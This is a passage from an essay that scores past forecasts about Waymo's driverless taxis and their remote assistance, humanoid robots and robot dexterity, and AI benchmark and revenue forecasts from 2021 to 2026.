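The difference is too large to be luck, but Waymo did the analysis, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose for comparison. The comparison also leaves out the ten cities where service began in 2026, where the cars have less experience. Waymo claims that at least 841 people avoided injury, but this is an estimate based on one injured person per crash.

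Even 270 million miles is not much evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used in 2016, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents over that distance. They calculated that a self-driving car would have to go at least 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than a human driver. Waymo has since passed 300 million miles, reaching that total by late October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026).

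California's regulator counts any contact as a collision, however minor. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state from July to September 2026, down from 291 in the previous three months, although its cars drove more miles. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. Driving without passengers can't explain the whole improvement, because collisions per ride also fell by about 29 percent.

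### People who help the cars

Brooks saw one of Waymo's remaining problems outside his house in November 2025. A delivery truck was parked on his steep San Francisco street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, and an empty Waymo coming downhill tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked towards the car to make it back up, but it tried to pass twice more. A human driver would have seen that the truck was not going to move and turned round. Eventually the car turned, paused, and drove back up the hill. Brooks infers that it had contacted a person for help.

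Waymo calls on such people through remote assistance. A remote employee looks at the car's camera images and answers its question or tells it where to go, but the car still steers and brakes. In the California data that Hubbard analysed, cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times from July to September, or once every 206 miles and about four times per 100 rides. These figures suggest that cars get help much less often than every few miles, which Brooks wrote was what people believed. The figures may miss help that a car received without stopping, so the true rate could be higher.

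Remote assistance lowers the reliability a car needs before it can work without a driver. A car that stops safely every 206 miles to request help can run a taxi service, whereas one that crashed that often could not. The car has to detect the situations it can't handle, which is easier than handling all of them. A forecaster who required a million miles between failures of any kind would have predicted too late a date for the first service, but would have been right that the cars couldn't operate without human help.

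The help costs money, though. The cars received help at the same rate per mile from April to June as from July to September, so a fleet that drives twice as far would need twice as much help unless the software improves. Waymo also uses an app called Honk to pay people around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which a taxi driver does without a separate call-out. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make a profit.

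On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars asked for help faster than its staff could answer. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark junction as if every road into it had a stop sign, as drivers are supposed to do, but a car sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Because staff could not keep up with the requests, cars waited and blocked junctions. Waymo then suspended the service in the area and told its cars to park.

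A company can manage with a small remote team as long as its cars get stuck at different times, but a power cut, an earthquake or a mobile network failure affects them all at once. Waymo responded by telling its cars when a power cut is under way, so that they can cross junctions more decisively, and by reviewing the checks, which dated from its early days with a smaller fleet. Brooks thinks Waymo should have made those checks unnecessary before putting so many cars on the road. Waymo also said it had trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its vehicles, but Brooks objects that they will already be busy in a disaster.

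Waymo has also had setbacks on freeways. In December 2025 its passengers could use them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 and began gradually restoring access at the end of July. Weekly rides fell in May and June, and Hubbard thinks the pause may explain that drop. California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9 percent below June, and Hubbard points out that this dip also coincided with the pause. They then rose by roughly a quarter in September.

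Driverless taxis have barely been tried in snow. When Brooks wrote at the start of 2026, Waymo hadn't said when it would serve any city with heavy snow. In September it opened in Denver, at first only to selected people who had downloaded its app (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). The first full winter there will be better evidence of how well the cars handle snow than any demonstration.

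### Christiano's second forecast

In July 2023, just after losing his 2016 bets, Paul Christiano made a new forecast in the comments below his post. He gave a 50 percent chance that a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities by January 2026.

Waymo was in only five cities when that month began. It had ten by March, but Orlando is not among the 50 largest, so the tenth qualifying city was Nashville, which opened between March and early July. A stricter scorer might exclude cities where people had to join a waiting list. Dallas and Houston opened to selected riders in February and to everyone in August, and San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). By that stricter standard, the condition was met by mid-October.

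It took about three years, or three years and three months, instead of two and a half. That delay is consistent with a 50 percent forecast, and this was a good one. Christiano also said he would bet at even odds on ten cities by July 2028, and he would have won with almost two years to spare. The ten cities in his 2016 bets didn't have to be among the largest. On a generous count, driverless taxis reached the tenth city in March 2026, two years and eight months after the deadline.

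His stricter forecast is doing worse. He gave a median of three and a half years, or January 2027, for services that could handle more than half of the commutes within each of ten cities. By Bloomberg's estimate, Waymo covered only about 50 of Houston's roughly 640 square miles in September. Waymo then added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week in October, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Even at that pace, ten cities are very unlikely to pass this test by January.

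### Brooks's forecasts from 2018

In most of the predictions he published on 1 January 2018, Brooks said that something would not happen before a certain year. The table lists several about driverless cars.

| Brooks's forecast | Not before | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None exists |
| Taxis with fixed pick-up points in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo is in 15 cities, without fixed points |
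| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Far fewer than 50 |
| A taxi with arbitrary pick-up points in one major US city | 2032 | San Francisco had one by the end of 2024, if remote assistance is allowed |
| Taxis on all streets in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | No service in either |

A "not before" forecast is easy to get right because it is correct even if the event never happens. Brooks was correct that no freeway would have a driverless lane before 2021. He also guessed which California freeway would get the first one, but nobody is planning a driverless lane there. A "not before" date is tested only when the event happens, and the strongest test so far is the 2032 forecast.

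On the simplest reading, Waymo beat Brooks's forecast by about eight years. Brooks wrote on 1 January 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", referring to the service he had forecast. He had expected companies to start with something like bus stops and expand that system to 50 cities before any company let passengers choose their destination freely in one, but Waymo skipped that stage. Waymo's cars stay inside a restricted area, which his forecast allowed.

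Brooks nevertheless does not count Waymo's cars as self-driving, because people help them remotely. He argues that the term originally meant having neither a driver on board nor a remote person controlling the car, and that companies rarely disclosed how often they relied on such people. The distinction matters because removing the driver was supposed to make taxis much cheaper to run, and the wages of remote staff reduce that saving. By that definition, Brooks was right about the technology, and the companies used the term "self-driving" for something different.

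Brooks has a point about cost, but the first reading is better for scoring his 2018 forecast, which doesn't mention remote help. He says that help makes the service less than Level 4, but SAE's 2021 definitions allow it. They distinguish remote assistance, where a person gives advice, from remote driving, where a person controls the car as it moves. A passenger who travels 200 miles with no driver and one answer from a remote worker has had the ride that Brooks thought was 14 years away. His objection would be much stronger if Waymo needed nearly as many people as an ordinary taxi company, but one stop every 206 miles doesn't suggest that.

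His forecast for 50 cities looks safer, and he will probably still be right about 2028. In January 2026 Brooks expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of the year and noted that it would have to multiply that by five in 2027 to prove him wrong. In February Waymo talked about expanding into more than 20 additional cities during the year. It was in 15 by October, already more than Brooks had expected, but it would still need to more than triple that number to reach 50, and only 15 more American cities were on its list of places to open next.

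### From a car anyone could buy to a taxi in a mapped area

When companies made their predictions in the 2010s, many people pictured a family car that would take its owner anywhere. Most now picture a taxi like Waymo's, which was achievable sooner because a taxi company can choose its streets, map them, keep its cars out of bad weather and have staff ready when one gets stuck. The owner of a private car would expect it to work on a country road in a snowstorm.

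The change also makes old forecasts harder to score. Brooks reviewed his chart of 20 executives' predictions from 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and he judged that none had come true, even late. A more generous scorer would say that taxis in mapped areas fulfilled some of the looser promises several years late. Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis in 2020 fails by either standard.

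The bet that Ryan Avent and Timothy Lee made in 2010 came due in 2026, when Avent's daughter turned 16. Lee has the better claim to the $500, because the bet was about cars being widely available to people without a licence, and most Americans live where no driverless taxi will pick them up. Avent's prediction that his daughter wouldn't need to learn to drive is close to true for a 16-year-old who lives and studies inside Waymo's service area in Phoenix or Nashville, where the company now lets teenagers aged 13 to 17 ride alone on an account linked to a parent's.

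Brooks can't use this change to defend his 2032 forecast, because that forecast was about taxis from the start. Christiano avoided the problem by asking whether people could hail a car in a stated number of cities. People could still argue about whether a service with a waiting list counted, but that changed the date by only a few months.

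## Robots for homes and factories

Most housework and factory work involves handling objects, which a self-driving car does not have to do. In January 2007 Bill Gates expected robots that could do such work to spread much as personal computers had.

### Gates's forecast and the robot vacuum cleaner

In *A Robot in Every Home*, Gates (2007) compared the robot industry with the computer industry of the mid-1970s, when Microsoft began. He imagined robots becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives". An illustration showed a home PC directing machines that folded laundry, cleaned floors, mowed the lawn and handed out food and medicine. Gates thought the industry mainly lacked common software that would run on many kinds of robot, and Microsoft had built programming tools to provide it. He set no date, and wrote that nobody could say when or even if the industry would take off.

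Gates also repeated some forecasts that had dates. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen. The Japanese Robot Association expected the personal robot industry to grow from about $5 billion a year to more than $50 billion by 2025. That required growth of about 14 percent a year, which wasn't extravagant, since computers had spread through American homes at close to that rate. Judging the forecast requires deciding whether camera drones count as personal robots.

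Of the machines in the illustration, the floor cleaner has spread furthest. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that iRobot, his old company, has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002 for about $200, so a family could try one without much risk. The robot had one task, and it didn't have to grasp or even recognise dirt. It could cross the same floor repeatedly until it had covered most of it.

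A robot vacuum cleaner's failures also did little harm. It weighs a few kilograms, moves slowly and can't fall on anyone. If it misses a corner or gets stuck under the sofa, the owner picks it up and restarts it. A vacuum that needs help once a week is still worth having, so it could be far less reliable than a self-driving car has to be.

None of this helped much with the rest of the housework. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could move around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By mid-2026 he knew of no such demonstration, and he now doubts that the products will arrive even by those dates.

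### Moravec's paradox

Gates wrote that it had been extremely hard to give robots abilities that people take for granted, such as grasping objects of different sizes and textures or telling an open door from a window. Perception and movement are harder to automate than much abstract reasoning, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, who programmed the slow Stanford cart of 1979, described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

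Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the parts of the brain that animals use to see and move. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so people are still rather bad at it, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to match them. People also use the older skills without conscious effort, which hides how much computation they take. A forecaster who ranks tasks by how difficult they feel will therefore get the order wrong.

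Researchers noticed the pattern only after decades of disappointing robots and improving chess programs. Nobody had listed tasks in advance, ranked them by evolutionary age and waited to see which ones machines mastered first. The usual examples also leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

Later events fit the theory only partly. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, yet computers improved at it quickly after 2012. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers years before AI systems proved famous open conjectures, even though mathematics is a far more recent human skill than getting around. Walking is also an ancient skill, but humanoid robots went from constantly falling over in 2015 (Quanta Magazine, 2026) to entering a half marathon in Beijing in 2026.

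Another explanation is that machines learn fastest where people have already recorded a lot of data. Engineers could collect billions of photographs and pages of text, but nobody had made a comparable record of what hands feel. Both explanations fit the clumsiness of today's robots, but this one gives more reason to expect improvement, because a company might be able to buy the missing data but can't reproduce hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

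### Tesla's targets

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Their makers argue that buildings and tools already suit that shape, so one kind of machine could do many jobs without changes to the workplace. The head of Figure, an American humanoid company, contrasts this with building millions of different robots for millions of tasks.

The best-known forecasts are Tesla's for its humanoid robot, Optimus. The table combines targets and outcomes from Fortune (2025), Fast Company Middle East, Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla*, and Lambert's (2026) *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

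| When Musk spoke | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | One or two thousand robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | None doing useful work in January 2026 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand built in 2025 | Close to 1,000 before production halted, according to two supply-chain sources |
| January 2025 | Sales to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Postponed |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

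Musk called the 2026 sales date a "very rough guess". Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 robots in 2025, but he said the company would probably miss that target. Over the 21 months from January 2025 to October 2026, the expected date for deliveries to outside customers moved back by about 15 months. If it kept slipping at that rate, deliveries would begin around the end of 2030. Two dates are a weak basis for a trend, but the slippage is somewhat faster than it was for Tesla's self-driving software.

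Tesla has started early production in Fremont, California, on a line it designed to make a million robots a year. It published no figures for output, orders or sales, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). Musk told investors in October that the robot's AI, hands and durability still needed work, and that a robot must not wear out after a month. On 3 December he said he expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026).

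### How many humanoids companies ship

Chinese companies make most humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, including 5,168 from AgiBot and 4,200 from Unitree, according to TechNode (2026). Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune (2026), which also uses Omdia's figures.

Shipments then grew very quickly, though estimates of the number differ. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports research firm IDC's count of almost 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry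 committee's claim of more than 40,000 for China alone. A forecast for 2026 that matches one count could therefore be off by a factor of two when checked against another.

Although one company's promises about useful robots were too optimistic in 2026, some forecasts of shipments that year were too low. In June, the bank Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 humanoid robots in 2026. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000 shipments worldwide by the end of September. Even if China's share was only 90 percent, that is over 34,000 in nine months. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, raised its 2026 target for its factory robots to 5,000, from a range of 2,000 to 3,000.

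Longer-range forecasts assume slower growth than in 2026, but from a much larger base. TechNode reports a forecast of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, or about 70 percent growth a year. Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) cites an RBC Capital Markets estimate of a $9 trillion "total addressable market" by 2050. An addressable market is what customers would spend if everyone who could use the product bought it, so that figure can't be scored as a sales forecast.

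The boldest claim came from the head of a humanoid company, who said the robots would be in 10 percent of American homes, or about 13 million, by 2030. Brooks objected that no technology had ever spread at anything like that rate, and that it would be many orders of magnitude faster than home computers. He exaggerates, since home computers took about nine years from 1977 to reach a tenth of homes, and humanoids would be spreading roughly twice as fast. But a family could already use a home computer in 1977, and no company has yet shown a humanoid that can do ordinary housework on its own.

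### What the robots do

A shipped robot may be doing useful work, with or without someone supervising, or it may be dancing for an audience or sitting in a laboratory. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 gives some idea of the mix. The last column applies its percentages to 22,000 robots.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and data production | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
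| Service and guidance, as in shops | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

In data production, people guide robots through tasks to record training examples. Some of the demand for humanoids therefore comes from companies that are still trying to make them useful.

About 4,000 humanoid robots went to factories and warehouses, many of them for trials. China made 556,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, about 43 for every humanoid. The founder of UBTECH said that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Such a robot could still be worth paying for, because in sixteen hours it would do as much as a person does in eight. But that depends on how long the robot lasts and how often someone has to help it. Nobody publishes a count of humanoids that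 work unsupervised.

Even so, the makers have paying customers. Unitree earned a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and AgiBot took in close to 2 billion yuan, or $300 million, in the first half, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). As with early chips, sales of today's limited robots can help pay for better ones. The comparison is weaker for robot hands, because a theme park can hire a robot to dance without needing it to pick anything up. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

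### The case for fast progress

Optimists expect robots to improve the way language models did, by learning from large amounts of data. The usual design is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Some newer versions also predict what will happen next, which should help with long tasks. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such robots need, told journalists in March 2025 that general-purpose robots were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

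Learning from examples already works for some tasks that older methods handled badly. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, says a person steers a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and engineers then train a network to copy the examples. Robots trained this way can now fold towels, even though a towel can crumple into countless shapes. Holson estimates their precision at 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for a towel but not for a button.

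Companies are also trying these models outside the laboratory. In March 2026 the Chinese company Galbot announced a successful test on the production lines of the battery maker CATL, which Counterpoint took as evidence that the robots could adapt quickly to new surroundings. Amazon built a robot model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and runs it on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub. These are better signs than a staged video, but the number of robots doesn't show how often they succeed, how fast they work or whether they can work in an unfamiliar room. A robot that succeeds at 99 percent of its grasps would complete a 50-grasp job without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time.

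More data might close that gap. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Ten thousand robots working twenty hours a day would collect about 23 years of practice every day. Tesla and Figure also train on video of people doing chores, which is far cheaper to collect. Optimists can add that many experts thought a machine could never use language well without experience of the world it describes. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him.

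### Brooks's objections and the replies

Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of legless ones to factories and laboratories. One worked in an Oregon factory for 35,236 hours. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. In March 2025 he predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He allows that robot hands may improve markedly by then and still fall far short of human ones. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* gives his full list of predictions.

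Brooks's main argument in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* is about touch. He points out that in earlier machine learning successes, engineers processed the raw signals first. They split sound into the frequencies that people need to understand speech, kept neighbouring pixels together in images and broke text into pieces of words. They could do this because people had spent decades or centuries learning to record sound, pictures and language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

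A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, even though she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. Brooks concludes that video alone can't teach a robot to be dexterous, because it doesn't record what the person felt.

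Readers of Brooks's article raised two good objections. One was that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently, so touch can't be essential for everything. The other was that a person who has just lost a sense is a poor guide to what a machine could learn without it, especially if the machine has other sensors. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from that of people with touch, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag by feel. He added that he was arguing only against using ordinary cameras as the sole source of data.

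Researchers are already collecting touch data. A group at MIT attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that a person can guide it through a task while the system records what the robot's fingers touch. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have developed a training method called touch dreaming, which Bild describes in *Do Androids Dream of Tactile Data?* as a way to give humanoids human-like dexterity. Billard (2025) also argues in *Robots that share our spaces require proprioception and a sense of touch* that robots working around people need touch. If touch data is what's missing, companies can start gathering it as soon as they find that camera data isn't enough. Brooks thinks this will take years of research, then years of laboratory work, and years more to reach customers.

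Better data would not fix the weakness of robot hands. Brooks says that after decades of attempts, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Factories mostly use two-fingered grippers and suction cups. Tesla's own account in October 2026 supports him. An Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts, and Musk explained that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also withstand constant wear, even though they can't heal as skin does.

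Walking humanoids can also hurt people when they fall. They use powerful motors to keep their balance, and during a fall their legs can swing hard into anyone nearby. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. Brooks estimates that it needs about eight times the energy to move, and its fall releases sixteen times as much energy as the smaller robot's, because the heavier body also drops twice as far. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. The emergency stop button used on industrial robots doesn't solve the problem, since cutting the power can make a balancing robot fall.

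Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International told Deccan Herald that humanoids were not inherently unsafe but needed clear guidelines. A commenter from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, told Brooks that factories can keep the robots behind barriers, as they do with other industrial robots. The commenter also called 24 months a "conservative timeline" for a robot safe enough to work outside the barriers in industry. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not. Twenty-four months from his September 2025 article is autumn 2027.

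His last objection is that people often control the robots remotely. By his account, every in-person demonstration of a humanoid handling objects has relied on remote operation, as did companies' plans at the start of 2026 for robots in customers' homes. A driverless taxi can earn money with occasional remote assistance, but a household robot that needs an operator for every movement still takes up one person's full time. Optimists can answer that these sessions also produce training data, so the robots might gradually stop needing operators. That would require each operator to handle more and more robots, and companies could measure and publish that ratio.

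### What would settle it by 2030

Holson has proposed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. One is to hang up a shirt that has a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button, and another is to clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Brooks's forecast about dexterity will have failed years early if a robot on sale by 2030 can do most of the fifteen tasks in homes it has never seen, at close to human speed and with no remote operator. His forecast about safety will fail if regulators let full-size walking humanoids work right beside people without a new kind of mechanical design.

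Brooks also made a riskier claim in September 2025, when he wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Moving boxes takes little dexterity, so profitable use in a warehouse could prove him wrong without any breakthrough in robot hands. The best evidence of a profitable deployment would be a customer that reorders thousands of robots because they cost less than the workers or machines it would otherwise use. Unitree's profits don't count because they come from selling robots and don't show that its customers profit from using them.

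The optimists would be wrong if home robots still need remote operators for ordinary chores in 2030, or if most factory humanoids are still in trials. Counterpoint's forecast provides another test. It expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment, research and data production as the main source of growth within five years. Anyone scoring that forecast should check what the service robots do, since a robot that greets visitors at a theme park is close to entertainment.

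Shipments of a million robots a year would not settle the argument, because Brooks too expects plenty of "humanoid robots" by about 2040. But he thinks most will have wheels and many will have grippers instead of fingers. Galbot, third in Counterpoint's ranking for the first half of 2026, already makes a two-armed model on wheels.

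## AI models since 2021

Forecasts about language models are often easy to score, unlike most older technology forecasts. Since 2021, researchers have asked forecasters to give probabilities for the results AI systems would get on public tests by a given date.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on four AI tests. The two most important were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

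| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Labelling photos altered to fool the software | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

When the contest opened, the best system solved 6.9 percent of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected that score to almost double in ten months, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected it to reach about 52 percent until 2025, and AI came within two points of that in 2022, three years early. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast was bold, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

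The 50.3 percent result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7 percent, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked too optimistic. Test scores can jump when a company publishes one new model, so it is harsh to judge a forecaster by the score on a single date.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance that the score would by then exceed the one already reached in June 2022. Eli Lifland, who also published a forecast, thought he had very probably given a result that high less than a 5 percent chance. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain some of the error on MMLU but much less of the error on MATH.

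Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, slightly below his median forecast. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. Weeks later, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3 percent on MATH, but that score wouldn't have counted because the contest didn't allow calculators.

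### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). They made forecasts about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects, and tried to change one another's minds. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened in AI.

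| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to one in the experts' favour. This overstates the evidence, because all four results depended mostly on how fast language models improved.

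The superforecasters' first answers were lower still. They gave about a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score would be above 55 percent in 2024, and the best score reached 50.3 percent around the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggests that some of them hadn't heard about the new result, though the experts may have.

The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. They underestimated software but overestimated industrial plants that somebody had to finance and build, so caution about new technology doesn't fully explain their errors.

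Other sets of AI forecasts from before 2021 look better. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 and found no overall bias towards faster or slower progress. When the forecasts were too optimistic, though, they tended to be so by a wide margin. A discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* also describes the experts as well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as their probabilities implied. Readers disagreed about some of the scoring, including whether an AI that writes good Python code should count if it isn't the type of neural network that the survey specified.

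### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the year's results with the median forecasts of 421 people, made around the end of 2024. The forecasters were recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
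|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
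| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group did well on most of the tests but badly underestimated revenue. Two errors of about equal size explain the miss, much as they explained the ITU's miss on mobile phones. The survey's starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.4, because it used OpenAI revenue from August 2024 and the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by December. The median answer also implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, but it grew 4.8 times during 2025, which accounts for another factor of 1.4.

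The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to make AI rank much higher among the public's concerns. So even people who believed AI was moving fast made forecasts that were too high on some subjects and too low on others.

### Todd's ranking

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared earlier forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He checked the numbers in his March 2025 article, the forecasts he made that August as a member of an expert panel, and the forecasts of other groups. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

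| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

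The task lengths are the time a human expert would need. Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still much too low. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent until 2030.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as most things they said would happen within six months took between six and 18 months.

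This ranking is less rigorous than the 2022 tournament's. Todd didn't ask the company heads the questions the panel answered, and there is no common score for all the groups. The results also come from one unusually fast period, when anyone who expected rapid progress would have looked skilful. But the superforecasters had also done worse than the experts on AI in 2022, so this ranking isn't the only evidence of that gap.

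AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the optimists doing much worse. By September it had marked only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the one predicting an Olympiad gold medal. One of the four misses was Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the loudest public predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and it counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true.

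Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realised that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

If a test score follows a logistic S-curve, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grows by the same percentage each month. AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 2 to 40.7 percent during 2025, which multiplied this ratio by 34. Extending the S-curve by nine months gives about 90 percent, close to the 94 percent that AI reached, while extending a straight line gives 70. A test also has a known ceiling of roughly 100 percent, whereas nobody knew how many people would want a mobile phone.

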